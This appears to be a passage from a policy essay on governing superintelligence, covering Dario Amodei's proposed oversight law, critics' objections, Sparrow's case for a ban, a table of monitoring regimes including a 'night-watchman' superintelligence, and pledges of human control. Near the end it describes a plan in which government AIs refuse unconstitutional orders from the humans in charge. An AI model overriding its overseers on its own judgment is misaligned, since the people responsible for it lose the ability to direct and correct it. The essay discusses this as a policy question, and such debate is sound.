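On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei proposed a milder law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists its main elements:

1. Companies would assess the risks of an advanced model before training it or using it internally.
2. Independent testers would examine it, and the government could block models it judged unsafe.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with nearly the same access as employees.
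4. A powerful new model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before it could help develop its successor.
5. Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before making their models more capable.

Amodei rejects a pause or ban as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning an industry's leading firms write the rules to suit themselves. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Sacks argued the rules impose fixed costs that big laboratories can absorb but that don't work for the many small custom models businesses use. In August he had compared Amodei's ideas to a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences.

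The charge is partly right, because a fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. A cost of $50 million a year would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion and 10% for one that earns $500 million. But small firms might not have to comply at all. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a June 2026 proposal by Anthropic that covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. If Congress kept those limits, ordinary start-ups would be exempt and the burden would fall hardest on companies just big enough to challenge the leaders.

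Critics also distrust the inspectors. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* points out that METR, one of the likely evaluators, gets part of its money from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, who is Amodei's sister. That is a conflict of interest. Yet METR called Anthropic's risk report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment, which an inspector beholden to Anthropic would be unlikely to do.

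According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who would hold a kill switch over it. Of the three limits Amodei proposes, only one restrains the government, which would have to follow a defined procedure before it blocked a model. The other two would let states pass stricter laws and let people still sue companies for harm.

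Zvi Mowshowitz has nearly the opposite worry in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, where he doubts that anyone can write a requirement for risk reports that a determined company couldn't game. Both worries could be right, because an agency that a clever company can easily fool may still be able to ruin a company that has offended the president.

The waiting period could help prevent a monopoly by slowing the feedback that lets a leader get further ahead in an intelligence explosion. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a 90-day wait is long by comparison. But an agency could choose the winner by extending the wait for one company and not for its rivals.

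### Building it as an act of aggression

Someone who values liberty can also ask what gives anyone the right to build a superintelligence. Sparrow thinks a concern for freedom is a strong reason to halt research that might lead to one, even a friendly one. He wants such research to be almost universally condemned and banned by international law, as the development of chemical and biological weapons is. He rejects the view that people will invent whatever they can, arguing that if it were true, people should worry just as much about genetically modified superintelligent tapirs.

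Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, though he thinks the benefits would have to be spectacular. He doesn't discuss who would enforce a halt. A republican has to address this, because inspectors with uncontrolled power would dominate people too.

The weapons treaties suggest that enforcement needn't require a world government. The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997, and by 2023 its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. Its inspectors work for a body with a few hundred employees and no army. But Syria went on using chemical weapons after it joined in 2013, and the Soviet Union signed the convention against biological weapons and then secretly built an enormous programme to make them. The world survived both violations but might not survive one country cheating on a ban on superintelligence,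 so that ban would have to be much stricter than the treaties Sparrow takes as his model.

Libertarians can reach Sparrow's conclusion without his theory of freedom. A man who fires a gun into a crowd for fun commits aggression even if he misses. A company that builds a machine with some chance of killing or enslaving everyone does something similar to people who never agreed to the risk. They may stop it by force, just as Nozick's agency may stop the man who plays Russian roulette on strangers.

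Some risks are small enough that whoever imposes them could compensate everyone exposed. Airlines, for example, could in principle pay the people whose houses they fly over for the chance of a crash. The developer of a superintelligence would have to pay in advance, because nobody could collect after a catastrophe. If the chance of killing everyone were 1%, and people accepted payment at a rate of $1 million per life, far below the more than $13 million that US regulators use, each person would be owed $10,000. The total for eight billion people would be $80 trillion, well over half of what the world earns in a year and more than any company could pay. If the chance were one in 100,000, each person would be owed $10, and the largest technology companies could afford the total of $80 billion.

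The argument therefore depends on the size of the risk, which nobody knows. Rothbard would have raised another difficulty. He allowed force only against a direct and immediate threat, and would have regarded most bans on risky behaviour as aggression. But his rule works badly for a threat that can't be stopped once it is immediate, and I find it hard to see why a libertarian should have to wait until then.

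Unlike Sparrow's argument, this one doesn't apply to a machine that would certainly never hurt or command anyone. It also justifies force only against people who try to build a superintelligence. Searching other people's computers needs a separate justification, which reopens the dispute with Thiel.

### Who would watch whom

A fair comparison must include the monitoring people would face if nobody stopped superintelligence, so the table lists a night-watchman AI alongside three ways of preventing or slowing superintelligence, including the 2025 proposal *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

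| Policy | Whom it watches | What for | Who watches | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's plan | The leading AI companies | Dangerous abilities, and new models put to work too soon | A government agency, licensed testers and evaluators inside the companies | Congress repeals it |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | AI developers, and anyone who possesses or funds a banned system | Superintelligence and six traits that could lead to it | A federal department | Congress repeals it |
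| The 2025 international agreement | Chip makers, AI researchers, and owners of more than about 16 advanced chips | Large training runs and forbidden research | Inspectors who answer to the member governments | Members end it or withdraw |
| Night-watchman AI | Anyone who could make a weapon of mass killing or a rival AI | Those weapons and AIs, and attempts to tamper with the watchman | A superintelligence | The major powers agree, and the AI complies |

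At present, the three human policies would put far fewer people under surveillance than the night-watchman would. The Act's ban on possession is the widest of the three, because anyone can download a capable model. Police enforce most bans on possession by following up tips, and miss a great deal. Someone who believed one missed copy could be fatal would want much wider searches.

The watchers also differ, because inspectors and officials are people who can leak, resign or refuse an order, and the public can still overpower the government that employs them. No agency in the first three rows would have the security that defines a singleton. A country as strong as China could leave the international agreement, so the agreement wouldn't be a singleton and might fail.

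Repealing a ban on superintelligence would be harder than promising to repeal it. A government that monitors every large computer might use what it learns against people campaigning to end the monitoring. It would also still have today's AI, which can already listen to far more telephone calls than any secret police could. One protection is to make the law expire automatically. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* describes a 2025 Senate bill that would have required a plan for continuous monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing, but LegisTrack notes that the bill's testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

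People can therefore still repeal a mistaken ban, even if it has done serious harm, but they probably can't remove a mistaken superintelligence. This favours a ban, provided it also binds the government that enforces it. If the army could go on building superintelligence while companies were forbidden to, the ban would give the state the monopoly that the ban's supporters fear.

### Which humans

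Governments have started to respond to the fear of rule by machines by promising that humans will stay in control. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a statement of 30 November 2026, British prime minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, endorsed the idea.

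Presidents Trump and Xi had discussed AI in Shenzhen earlier that month. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that, according to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". In September, Trump had told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

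None of these statements specifies which humans should be in control. A dictator with an obedient superintelligence would satisfy the principle, as would Trump and Xi if each controlled one. Burnham's plan does include independent checks and the disclosure of risks, which would help outsiders learn what those in control were doing. Casar comes closer to the problem when he warns of superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans".

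In a memo published the same day as Burnham's call, Sam Altman and his OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman argued that even a perfectly aligned AI might be impossible to control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. They want shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Such limits would help overseers judge what the AI was doing, but they wouldn't settle who the overseers should be.

Taken literally, the principle of human control could even remove a protection. Fisher's plan relies on government AIs that refuse unconstitutional orders, but an AI that always obeyed the human in charge would carry them out. To protect freedom, the principle would have to give courts, legislatures and voters authority over the person giving the orders.
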